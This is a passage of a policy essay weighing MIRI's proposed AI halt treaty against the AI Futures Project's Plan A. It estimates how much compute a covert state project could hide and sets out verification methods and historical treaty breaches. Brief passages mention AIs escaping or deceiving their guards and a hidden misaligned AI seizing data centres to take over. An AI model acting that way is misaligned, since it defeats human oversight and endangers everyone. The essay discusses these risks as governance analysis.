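Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the alternative is worse. If a company built an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, they expect it would be controlled by between one and ten people, who might keep that power permanently. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it doesn't answer Belrose, who thought a worldwide pause was much more likely to lead to tyranny than failed alignment was to lead to catastrophe.

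Plan A allows far more AI, so it needs a different kind of surveillance. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, governments would have physical access to nearly everything that passes through AI data centres, in readable form. The plan promises that some services will keep no record of what their users type. But it reserves only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for services that firmly guarantee this, while as many as 100 billion would carry no such guarantee. The critic compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer, in a world where people use AI to run their businesses and political campaigns.

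Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share and without its ban on new open-weight models. He also thinks the plan would disperse power, because more companies in more countries would have the best AI and the public could see how they trained it. Another commenter asked why China, or any government, would choose Plan A over the same plan without the privacy. The American and Chinese governments would check each other for hidden chips, but neither would have much reason to check whether the other was reading its own citizens' conversations.

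### How long a treaty could last

Barnett also worried that a pause might continue long after it stopped being worthwhile. MIRI's draft has no end date. Governments could lift the ban once alignment researchers had several years of success and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and once strong controls against misuse were in place. They might also insist on solving unemployment or the concentration of power first. Since both superpowers must agree to any change, either could keep the ban in force indefinitely, for instance because it was behind and preferred the status quo.

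A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its AI chips and chip factories. The others could still attack it if it resumed developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that such threats may not be enough, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Members could also install switches that let each superpower shut down the other's chips, or use chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences.

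Alexander thinks the greatest danger of going slowly is that the agreement collapses before anyone has used the time. Leaders change, disputes over other matters can undermine the agreement, and with each year of delay a secret project becomes more threatening and computers become more powerful. He also expects the danger from AI to fall as alignment research advances, while nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that AI might prevent remain possible. He would therefore finish within a decade or two.

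Suppose the treaty has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. If research has a 10% chance of producing a lasting remedy each year, the remedy comes first about 69% of the time. If that chance is only 2%, which is closer to MIRI's view of alignment, the remedy comes first about 29% of the time. Raising this to roughly even odds would require cutting the yearly chance of collapse to 2%, which means the treaty would last fifty years on average. MIRI's position therefore requires an unusually durable treaty, while Plan A depends on AIs built in the 2030s speeding up alignment research without escaping or deceiving their guards.

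MIRI's researchers list many ways in which their own agreement could fail:

- A country outside it builds superintelligence despite the embargo and the threats.
- A member runs a secret state project.
- Researchers make a sudden breakthrough that greatly reduces the compute needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a sevenfold saving by itself.
- Someone succeeds with a kind of AI that needs few specialised chips.
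- A member openly breaks the agreement and trains a superintelligence on its existing chips before the others can stop it. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them might give the others a decade or more to react, but people would lose the use of today's AI.
- Governments act too late, when chips have spread widely or existing models are already good enough to do AI research.

The last of these may already be happening. The draft mainly controls training, because Scher and colleagues thought that running the models of August 2025 could not contribute much to building a superintelligence. By October 2026, METR was assessing how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. A treaty signed now would have to require monitoring of what existing models are working on as well as what people are training, and Scher and colleagues do not know how difficult that would be.

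They also describe a choice national leaders might face even if the treaty worked for years. A government that suspected a hidden project abroad would have to weigh the risk that the project succeeds against the risk of leaving the treaty and building superintelligence itself.

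## Estimates of what a secret project could achieve

A leader who suspects another country is hiding an AI project needs to know how many chips the project could have, how long it could stay hidden and how far it could get in that time. The AI Futures Project has tried to answer these questions for its Plan A. In the group's story, *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029, and the group considers what China could do if it cheated from the start.

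### How many chips could go missing

Most AI chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they are as big as small cities and use a power plant's worth of electricity, as Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A*. Inspectors could trace most of the rest through the records of the few companies that design and make them. TSMC alone manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% for a secret project.

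The group also estimated what share of the world's AI computing power China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of cheating. It assumed that China began a year before the deal and that the United States carried out the plan competently. Its 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4%. The group expects the world to have about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, so this range equals 200,000 to 2.8 million of them. Its central estimate is about 1.5 million, and one branch of the story assumes 500,000.

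The missing 1.5% is therefore a pessimistic figure if it means 1.5% of the world's chips. But Alexander also applies it to each country's own chips, which would make the number of missing chips much smaller. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips, 1.5% of those would be 0.15% of the world's total.

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips governments lose track of today. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, and the wide range shows how poorly these chips are counted. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company data to show that restricted Nvidia chips were still getting through two years later. Kondi also examined who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer that American officials were already scrutinising. At 2025 prices, $4.6 billion would buy about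 150,000 H100s.

These losses occurred under export controls, which are much weaker than a treaty with inspections. Buyers in China do not have to declare their chips to American officials or let anyone count them. CNAS recommended some of the missing measures, including a duty to notify the American government when controlled chips change hands abroad, and software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. But chips that disappeared before a treaty began would be the hardest to find afterwards, so loosening export controls now would leave a larger secret stock when a treaty took effect.

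### What the missing chips could compute

Suppose the world has 15 million H100-equivalents and 1.5% of them, or 225,000, are missing. If someone gathered them in one place and ran them at 40% of full speed, they would perform

225,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 9 × 10^19 operations a second.

At that speed they would reach 10^26 operations in about 13 days. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train. The table repeats the calculation with the AI Futures Project's larger stock for 2029.

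| World's chips (H100-equivalents) | Missing chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 225,000 (1.5%) | 13 days | 2.8 × 10^27 |
| 200 million | 500,000 (0.25%) | 6 days | 6.3 × 10^27 |
| 200 million | 1.5 million (0.75%) | 2 days | 1.9 × 10^28 |
| 200 million | 3 million (1.5%) | 23 hours | 3.8 × 10^28 |

Finding 98.5% of the chips would therefore not stop a determined state from training a model with as much compute as some of today's best. Even the smallest stock in the table would exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about three hours. The missing 1.5% also becomes more dangerous as the world builds more chips, which is a reason to start tracking them early.

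But to train a model on chips scattered over many owners and cities, a secret project would have to bring them together, or link them well enough to exchange huge amounts of data, and then power them. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 225,000 of them would need almost 160 megawatts before cooling. Newer chips use less power for the same amount of computation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the largest machine of 2030 will perform 2 × 10^22 operations a second, use 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, which works out at about 450 watts and $10,000 for each H100-equivalent. On those figures, a secret project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need about 675 megawatts and $15 billion of hardware. A large state could afford a project of that size, but it would be hard to hide.

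Outsiders already find and measure large data centres. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the power, computing capacity and cost of the largest ones. Their owners are mostly not trying to hide them, though, so this is weaker evidence that outsiders could find a site that a government was hiding. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think secret data centres may be difficult to detect and expect developers to get better at training one model across many sites, so they would concentrate on tracking chips from the factory onwards.

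### Why the plan's authors expect a cheat to fall behind

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development until it is far more capable than people. The group expects it to take this long mainly because research depends heavily on compute. In the branch of the scenario where the cheat has 500,000 H100-equivalents, lawful developers use about 100 million for AI research, 200 times as many.

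The formula for research speed that Tadepalli used gives a rough check on the group's estimate. If the secret project had as many researchers as all the lawful ones but only 0.5% of their compute, it would move at 0.005^0.45, or 9%, of their speed, and take 11 years to do what they could do in one. With 3 million H100-equivalents, the full 1.5%, it would take about five years. By this formula, the larger project could do two years of the lawful developers' full-speed research in a decade, so the group's estimate is reassuring only if superintelligence would take the lawful developers more than two years at full speed.

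The formula favors the secret project in one respect, because it assumes more staff than such a project could probably employ. If AIs did the research instead, their number would also depend on the number of chips. A project with 3% of the lawful research compute would therefore move at about 3% of the speed, taking about 33 years to do one year's work. Its chips would also wear out, perhaps after about five years, and the factories that could replace them would be under inspection.

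Lawful developers would meanwhile keep adding chips. If the world's stock grew a hundredfold, as the group envisages, a secret project that started with 1.5% of it would then hold 0.015%. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his July interview, Kokotajlo concludes that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep up.

For people who fear a single misaligned superintelligence, however, a secret project's share of the world's chips matters less than what it could build. One critic of the plan pointed out that a human brain may perform only about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as one H100. If a secret project discovered a method as efficient as the brain, it could run over a million human-level AIs on 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Nobody knows how to do this, and the comparison between brains and chips is very rough, but it would remain possible even with 200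 times as many chips in lawful use.

The group is unsure of its figures. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) writes that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that more work could improve the analysis significantly. The deadline for using the deal is also uncertain. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary, reports that the plan assumes ten years before untrackable compute becomes feasible. Alexander thinks it may be a few decades before academic hardware is good enough to train a dangerous AI, after which a few scattered supercomputers would be enough to cheat.

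The deal may collapse openly sooner than either. Lifland, who co-wrote the plan, puts the chance that it dissolves or is badly impaired within five years at roughly 35% to 40%. If that risk stayed constant, it would reach about 60% over ten years. By the group's estimates, the deal would probably fail or weaken before a secret project could succeed, and each side would be more likely to face a rival that had openly stopped complying than one that had won in secret.

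### How inspectors would check

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to keep track of chips once inspectors know where they are. If governments let them in, inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Chips could also report their own location by exchanging timed signals with computers around the world, but chipmakers would first have to make the chips much harder to tamper with. Most of the technical methods need years of development, but Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verifiable very soon, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

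Locating a chip doesn't show how it is being used. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking that owners truthfully describe the work they declare and checking that no work goes undeclared, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. They propose six layers of verification.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
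|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential checks | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices on the network | Inspectors compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors in data centres | Measurements such as power use show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | The technology has unsolved problems |
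| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations and receive protection | Success depends on how loyal the staff are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another's projects | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any layer could verify compliance alone. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but warn that cheaters will probably be able to evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Governments could use the other three layers much sooner, and those layers matter most against a hidden data centre, since a device attached to a declared chip can't monitor an undeclared one.

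Several methods of detecting a secret project are much better than one if they fail independently. Suppose that whistleblowers, interviews and spies each have an independent 20% chance a year of exposing the project. The chance that at least one exposes it within two years is then 74%. But a government that could keep its staff loyal might defeat all three at once. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be only 36% over two years, though it would rise to 89% over ten. Anything that slows the project therefore also makes it more likely to be discovered before it finishes.

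A warning may still be too ambiguous to act on. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is hiding a project, and then receives a suspicious report of a kind that would appear 60% of the time if the project existed and 20% if it didn't. The report raises the probability to 25%. Bombing a data centre at that probability would be a mistake three times out of four, while ignoring the report could let a real project finish. More inspections could establish whether the project exists, so the right to demand them quickly is important.

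The equipment would be cheap compared with the data centres it monitors. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that it would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. For the $200 billion machine projected for 2030, the added cost would be $200 million to $2 billion. According to Alexander, the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, so a treaty signed in a crisis would have to begin with people counting chips.

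Friedman objects that even good equipment would not make the agreement "trustless", as its supporters call it. Each side would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever judges the evidence. He adds that the AI Futures Project concedes in its own assessment that many essential systems do not yet exist. He is right that some trust would remain, but the layers of verification are meant to let governments catch a false declaration, and they don't all depend on the same people. It is harder to answer his point that monitoring may show that a state has broken a rule without giving that state a reason to keep the agreement.

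### Research that needs few chips

Counting chips works poorly against someone who only wants to discover better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had found about half of these innovations with less than eight H100-equivalents. The median innovation took around 10^21 operations in total, which eight H100s running at 40% of full speed would finish in under four days. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no mechanism that could reliably find them all.

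Many discoveries made on eight chips don't work in large models. Testing one at scale takes far more compute, which makes the researcher easier to notice. Scher therefore gives high priority to reviewing the code for training runs on monitored chips and rejecting any method that is neither approved nor already known. This would keep a cheat from using a lawful data centre to exploit a secret discovery, but it would not stop a state that also had a large secret data centre. Scher considers that case the most difficult challenge.

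The review is one of 28 mechanisms that Scher lists for finding hidden projects, watching organisations that do similar lawful work, checking how people use declared chips, and keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. For example, AI systems could screen a company's code and pass only suspicious findings to inspectors, or auditors could work full-time inside the company, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear plants since 1978. Whistleblowers could receive large rewards, as they do under an American programme for reporting financial crime, which gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties and has paid over $2 billion since 2010.

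International search warrants would help too, because researchers usually leave notes and records of their experiments. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows short-notice inspections at any site in a member country. The country has no right to refuse, though no member has ever requested such an inspection. MIRI's draft treaty is less strict, because either superpower could block an inspection.

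A ban could slow research even if inspectors missed many small experiments, because investors would withdraw and most researchers would obey the law. Their compliance might provide most of the ban's benefit. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of at most 1.2 a year instead of 6. A hundredfold reduction would then take at least 26 years instead of 2.6.

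AI systems that can do AI research could make a secret project easier to hide. Today such a project needs scarce experts, probably from a pool of tens of thousands at most, and any of them might reveal it. If an AI could do their work, the project would need only chips and a copy of the AI, and copies are much harder to find than people. Scher would try to prevent the development and spread of such systems, but AI companies are already working to build them. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify limits on research, and he warns that governments could misuse the verification methods for surveillance and political repression.

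### Methods that nobody can recall

Even a secret project that discovers nothing itself can use what others publish, which makes research transparency the most serious weakness of Plan A. Plan A concedes the problem in its example of AIs that learn on the job. In a passage quoted by the critique *AI 2040*, it says the discovery would be "a huge gift" to any secret project. Governments could forbid lawful companies to use the method, but people would still know it.

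Suppose superintelligence would take 10^29 operations with present methods. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40% of full speed, would need about 16 years. If someone then published a method ten times as efficient, the same project would need about 19 months. The new method would make the secret project dangerous much sooner, even though lawful developers would still have 200 times as many research chips.

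Under the plan, most progress would therefore come from additional chips, which a secret project cannot copy. The plan would also steer companies towards improvements in methods that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of training tasks or techniques that work only in very large models. A supporter of this approach claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, most published discoveries would help a secret project less than they help its lawful competitors. But governments can't control what researchers discover or when, and one simple idea from the remaining 10% could undo years of steering.

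A full halt that also restricts research avoids most of this problem. A secret project would keep the research published and the models downloaded before the halt, but would receive little afterwards. For someone who expects any superintelligence to kill everyone, this is a strong reason to prefer the halt, because it slows the most dangerous project in the world even if nobody finds that project.

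The drawback of a halt is that lawful AI stops improving while a secret project can continue. If lawful models had stopped at 10^26 operations, a secret project with 225,000 H100-equivalents could perform 28 times as many in a year. It could soon have a much better model, and the others would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with. One of Plan A's authors thinks that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A in 2040, but might gain a lot after a long halt.

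A critic replied that governments frightened enough to halt AI would be afraid to build it in secret, and estimated the chance that spies would discover such a project at above 70%. The critic also expected a hidden AI to have more trouble taking over the world after a halt, because it would have to build its own data centres and robot factories, which others could see and bomb. Under Plan A, it could seize vast existing ones. Someone else answered that countries would still be tempted despite their fear, since each would gain power by having a slightly stronger AI than the agreement allowed.

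Under Plan A, the protection that comes from lawful companies having stronger AI may also not last. Once those companies stop in the mid-2030s, a secret project can catch up, as it could during a halt. In the scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists, because lie detectors and monitoring have improved. If those tools work less well than expected, a secret project will also have had access to a decade of research published under Plan A.

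The choice between the designs therefore depends on what people fear a cheating government will do. Plan A is better against a government that wants to use a somewhat stronger AI to dominate its rivals, because lawful AIs can help them resist. A halt is better against a government about to build something it cannot control, because lawful AIs may be no defence and a halt leaves the cheat less to copy. Both work much better if they begin before AIs can do AI research without people. One of Plan A's authors warned that secret projects would be far more worrying if the deal started after that point.

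## Past bans that some countries or individuals ignored

Governments have secretly run large projects in breach of a ban. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else, then negotiated a worldwide ban with the Soviet Union. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

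### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. Soviet officials could therefore hide weapons work in laboratories that seemed to be developing medicines. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that the Soviet agency Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people across 52 sites at its peak, and that the Defence Ministry's own facilities employed another 15,000. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of any Biopreparat site's activity.

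Other governments did not learn the full scale of this until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. The first, Vladimir Pasechnik, arrived in Britain 14 years after the convention took effect. If whistleblowers had a 20% chance of exposing a secret project each year, as in the previous section's example, a project would stay hidden for 14 years only about 4% of the time. This is one extreme case, but it suggests that the yearly chance can be much lower in a closed country, even when the project employs 65,000 people.

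Western governments had also stopped monitoring the biological threat carefully. Davis writes that after the United States disarmed and the convention came into being, these governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and moved their experts to other work. In 1979, the year anthrax escaped in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, a senior British official still called the biological threat "nebulous". An AI treaty could also make governments less watchful if they assumed that signing it had solved the problem.

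The programme continued even after it was discovered. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but talks about access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and Leitenberg reported that three of them were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Western aid did help convert the Biopreparat sites to civilian work.

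The American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons is the nearest historical equivalent to a leading developer stopping alone, and many people in the Soviet programme did not believe it had happened. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) writes that former weapons scientists told him the KGB had said the United States was secretly continuing, so they had to continue too. Soviet officials toured former American weapons buildings in 1972, but their leader complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had itself encouraged such suspicions through a double agent, who told Soviet intelligence until 1971 that a secret American programme existed. Leitenberg doubts that this deception affected the Soviet decision. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials must have known the truth, but that the military regularly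 exaggerated American threats, which helped it win money for its projects.

American restraint still removed a large danger, because American plants had been able to produce 650 tons of biological agents a month. The convention's effect is harder to judge. Carus (2018), in *Biological Weapons*, counts about two dozen countries that probably had programmes at some time in the past century. Most programmes were small and short-lived, and he knows of only two with a sophisticated ability to cause mass casualties over large areas. But the number of active programmes may have peaked as late as 1990, at about eight. Countries are known to have used biological weapons very little since 1945, though that may be due as much to fear of retaliation as to the convention.

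### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He had earlier warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). There were five nuclear powers at the end of 1964, and there are nine today (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026).

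Kennedy based his 1963 forecast on a secret study that named eight countries likely to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. Carl Robichaud, in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, lists them as China, India, Israel, South Africa, Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden. Only the first four eventually built nuclear weapons. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored acquiring nuclear weapons, 17 that launched a weapons programme and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. South Africa later dismantled its arsenal, so nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

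The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 achieved partial coordination. Its non-nuclear members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built their own, so they correspond to unregulated developers. Iraq, Libya and North Korea correspond to rogue developers because they joined the treaty and then violated it.

Inspectors uncovered and destroyed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991, after the Gulf War. Until then, inspectors had mostly visited sites that governments declared. Libya gave up its programme in 2003. Neither country had succeeded in making a bomb, according to a New York Review of Books review of Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's history of the two programmes. North Korea did make one, even though inspectors discovered in the 1990s that it had secretly extracted plutonium. Other governments had years of warning but did not stop it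 from leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and testing a weapon in 2006.

No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and its inspections, and only North Korea has withdrawn, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* This record doesn't prove that the treaty works, because countries that didn't want nuclear weapons had the least reason to refuse to sign. Of the 13 statistical studies described in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for differences in countries' interest in nuclear weapons by comparing members with non-members that had seemed about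 equally likely to join. They estimated that a member had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for a non-member. Their method cannot fully correct for ambitions that governments conceal.

Robichaud attributes the low number of nuclear states to several pressures that built up over decades. The superpowers protected allies that gave up the bomb. After India's test in 1974, countries that exported nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls. Countries that cheated risked sanctions or air strikes, and more governments came to think that they neither needed nor wanted nuclear weapons. The early rules were weak, and governments strengthened them only after the Indian test and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. This history is encouraging for a treaty that has time to improve, but governments won't have thirty years to fix the loopholes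 in an AI treaty if superintelligence is a few years away.

Kennedy's mistaken forecast may also have helped prevent the outcome it predicted. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) describes the fear that nuclear power would spread the bomb as at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because officials who believed it took steps to prevent proliferation. People who say nobody can stop the spread of AI are repeating a prediction that was common about nuclear weapons in the 1960s and turned out too pessimistic.

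The treaty did much less to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union were still aiming 57,000 nuclear weapons at each other when the Cold War ended. An AI pause would instead have to start with the countries and companies in the lead, which have the most to give up.

### A banned gas that scientists could trace

CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries had to stop producing it by 2010. But in 2018, scientists reported that emissions had been rising for about five years.

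In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying chemical, to eastern China. Monitoring stations on a Japanese and a South Korean island detected spikes of the gas when polluted air blew over them, and the researchers used weather models to work out where the air had come from. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, probably because factories were secretly making new CFC-11. This explained some 40% to 60% of the worldwide increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also found widespread illegal use among Chinese foam makers, as it reports in *New atmospheric study pinpoints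 large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*.

The cheating then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reports that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, less than the roughly 7,200 tonnes it emitted each year before the rise began. The Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants, which they had little reason to protect because private businesses ran them, not the state. A government would likewise have little reason to protect a lab that secretly trained a forbidden model against its wishes, but it would not stop training it had ordered itself just because a foreign scientist had detected it.

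The Protocol reduced the total harm despite the cheating, because emissions had been falling since the 1980s and the illegal factories added only a small fraction of what the ban had removed. But nobody traced all of the increase. The Conversation (2019) described gaps in the global network that detects regional emissions, so similar factories elsewhere might have escaped notice.

### A scientist and a cult

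In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese rules had forbidden this since 2003. According to Chinese investigators, he had recruited couples from 2017 and used a forged ethics approval. A few foreign scientists knew of his plans but did not make them public. A third edited child was born later, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison.

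One man and a small team broke a rule that almost every geneticist supported, and the world learned of it mainly because he wanted recognition. Someone who wanted power or money would have had good reason to keep it secret. But the harm was limited to three children and their families, and no wave of imitators followed.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, wanted to kill large numbers of people. It set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and sprayed what it thought was botulinum toxin from trucks near American bases and the Japanese parliament. Its crude methods made the toxin harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. In 1993 it released anthrax over a neighbourhood, where residents complained of the smell and some pets died, but no people were hurt.

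The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It killed people with the nerve gas sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, and in March 1995 it released sarin in the Tokyo underground. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) reports that the Tokyo attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500. No arms treaty deterred the cult, and the police had not stopped it during its five years of work on weapons.

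In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) notes that the cult failed despite having plenty of money, dedicated staff and strong motivation, and concludes that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than many people claim. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, explained that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

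AI weakens this kind of protection because a copy of an AI model has the same abilities as the original, whereas a cult that obtained a culture of anthrax still had to learn how to turn it into a weapon. A small group might also keep trying after it fails. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, found that repeated failures did not dissuade Aum.

### Breaches that nobody found

The breaches described here stayed hidden for anywhere from about a year and a half (He's) to 14 years or more (the Soviet Union's). These figures probably make detection look easier than it is, because they exclude any breach that never came to light. If inspectors found half of all secret projects within five years and never found the rest, every known project would have stayed hidden for less than five years. Carus notes that many biological programmes were so small that outsiders identified them only after they had ended.

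Historians may also undercount the countries that a treaty or an ally discouraged from seeking a weapon, because a government that dropped the idea after a private conversation may have left no documents. It is therefore impossible to calculate from these cases what share of would-be cheats a ban deters.

Suspicions of cheating can also be wrong. Iraq had made biological weapons in secret and filled missiles with them by the end of 1990. It said it had destroyed them in 1991, but in 1999 Davis wrote that United Nations inspectors had no confidence that it had abandoned its programme. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, partly because of such suspicions, and found no stockpiles. Iraq's earlier lies had made it hard to believe that the weapons were gone. A country that had once cheated on an AI agreement could similarly struggle to prove that it had stopped.

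### Harm that adds up and harm from a single breach

Each tonne of CFC-11 does roughly the same damage to the ozone layer, whoever emits it. If 18 of 20 equal producers stop, the damage falls by 90%, even if the other two continue. "Somebody else will do it anyway" is therefore a poor reason to keep causing harm of this kind.

The objection to a partial pause is much stronger when one violator can cause the whole catastrophe, as in Bostrom's hypothetical example of a pathogen that kills billions after one release. Stopping 18 of 20 projects to build such a pathogen would only delay the danger until one of the other two finished.

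Nuclear weapons fall between these extremes. One nuclear war could be catastrophic, but a country that acquires the bomb does not necessarily start one. If each nuclear state had an independent 0.1% chance of starting a nuclear war in any year, the chance of at least one war in fifty years would be 1 − 0.999^450, or 36%, with nine such states. With the 25 that Kennedy feared, it would be 71%. The numbers are invented, but they show why limiting the spread was worthwhile even though several countries ignored the limits. When each country adds only a small risk, the total risk depends heavily on how many countries have the bomb.

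People who cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty in favour of a partial pause assume that each AI project adds only a small risk. Pessimists like those at MIRI would reject that assumption.

Late detection could be more dangerous with AI than it was under these earlier bans. The Soviet Union violated the biological convention for 14 years without causing a disaster on the scale that people feared, because it stored its weapons and did not use them in a war. Illegal CFC-11 did damage gradually, so scientists who found it after five years could still prevent most of the harm. But if a misaligned superintelligence starts to act against people as soon as someone runs it, discovering the project afterwards is too late. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade, though this is less reassuring given that the Soviet programme also stayed hidden for more than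 a decade.

### How AI compares

| | Can outsiders see it? | Cost | Suppliers | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Poorly, because the work looks like medical research | Low for a small programme | Many | None for the weapons, high for the methods |
| Nuclear weapons | Fairly well, because fuel plants are large | High, though poor countries have managed it | Few | None for the weapons, high for nuclear power |
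| CFC-11 | Yes, once it is in the air near a monitoring station | Low | Many small factories | Modest, because substitutes exist |
| Gene-edited babies | Only if someone talks | Low | Many clinics and laboratories | Small so far |
| Sarin | Poorly | Within reach of a rich cult | Many | None |
| The most capable AI | Large data centres yes, small experiments no | Billions of dollars a year | Few chipmakers, but anyone can copy a released model | Very high |

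Of the technologies covered by past bans, nuclear weapons come closest to the most capable AI in their need for rare equipment. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains the spread of nuclear weapons largely by the dealings between suppliers, buyers and the states that block sales. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to block sales even though they were rivals. For now, governments can control the supply of AI chips through even fewer suppliers, but this control would weaken if China learned to make equally good chips and sold them to countries that the United States was trying to exclude.

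A large AI data centre is easier to find than a weapons laboratory, but what happens inside is harder to judge. Biopreparat's buildings were visible too, but officials lied about their purpose. AI training releases no gas that a neighbouring country could measure, so a treaty would depend more on access to the sites. Companies have resisted such access before, and AI companies have more valuable secrets to protect than those companies did. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States rejected a draft plan for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, arguing that it would miss some cheats and endanger the biotechnology and pharmaceutical industries.

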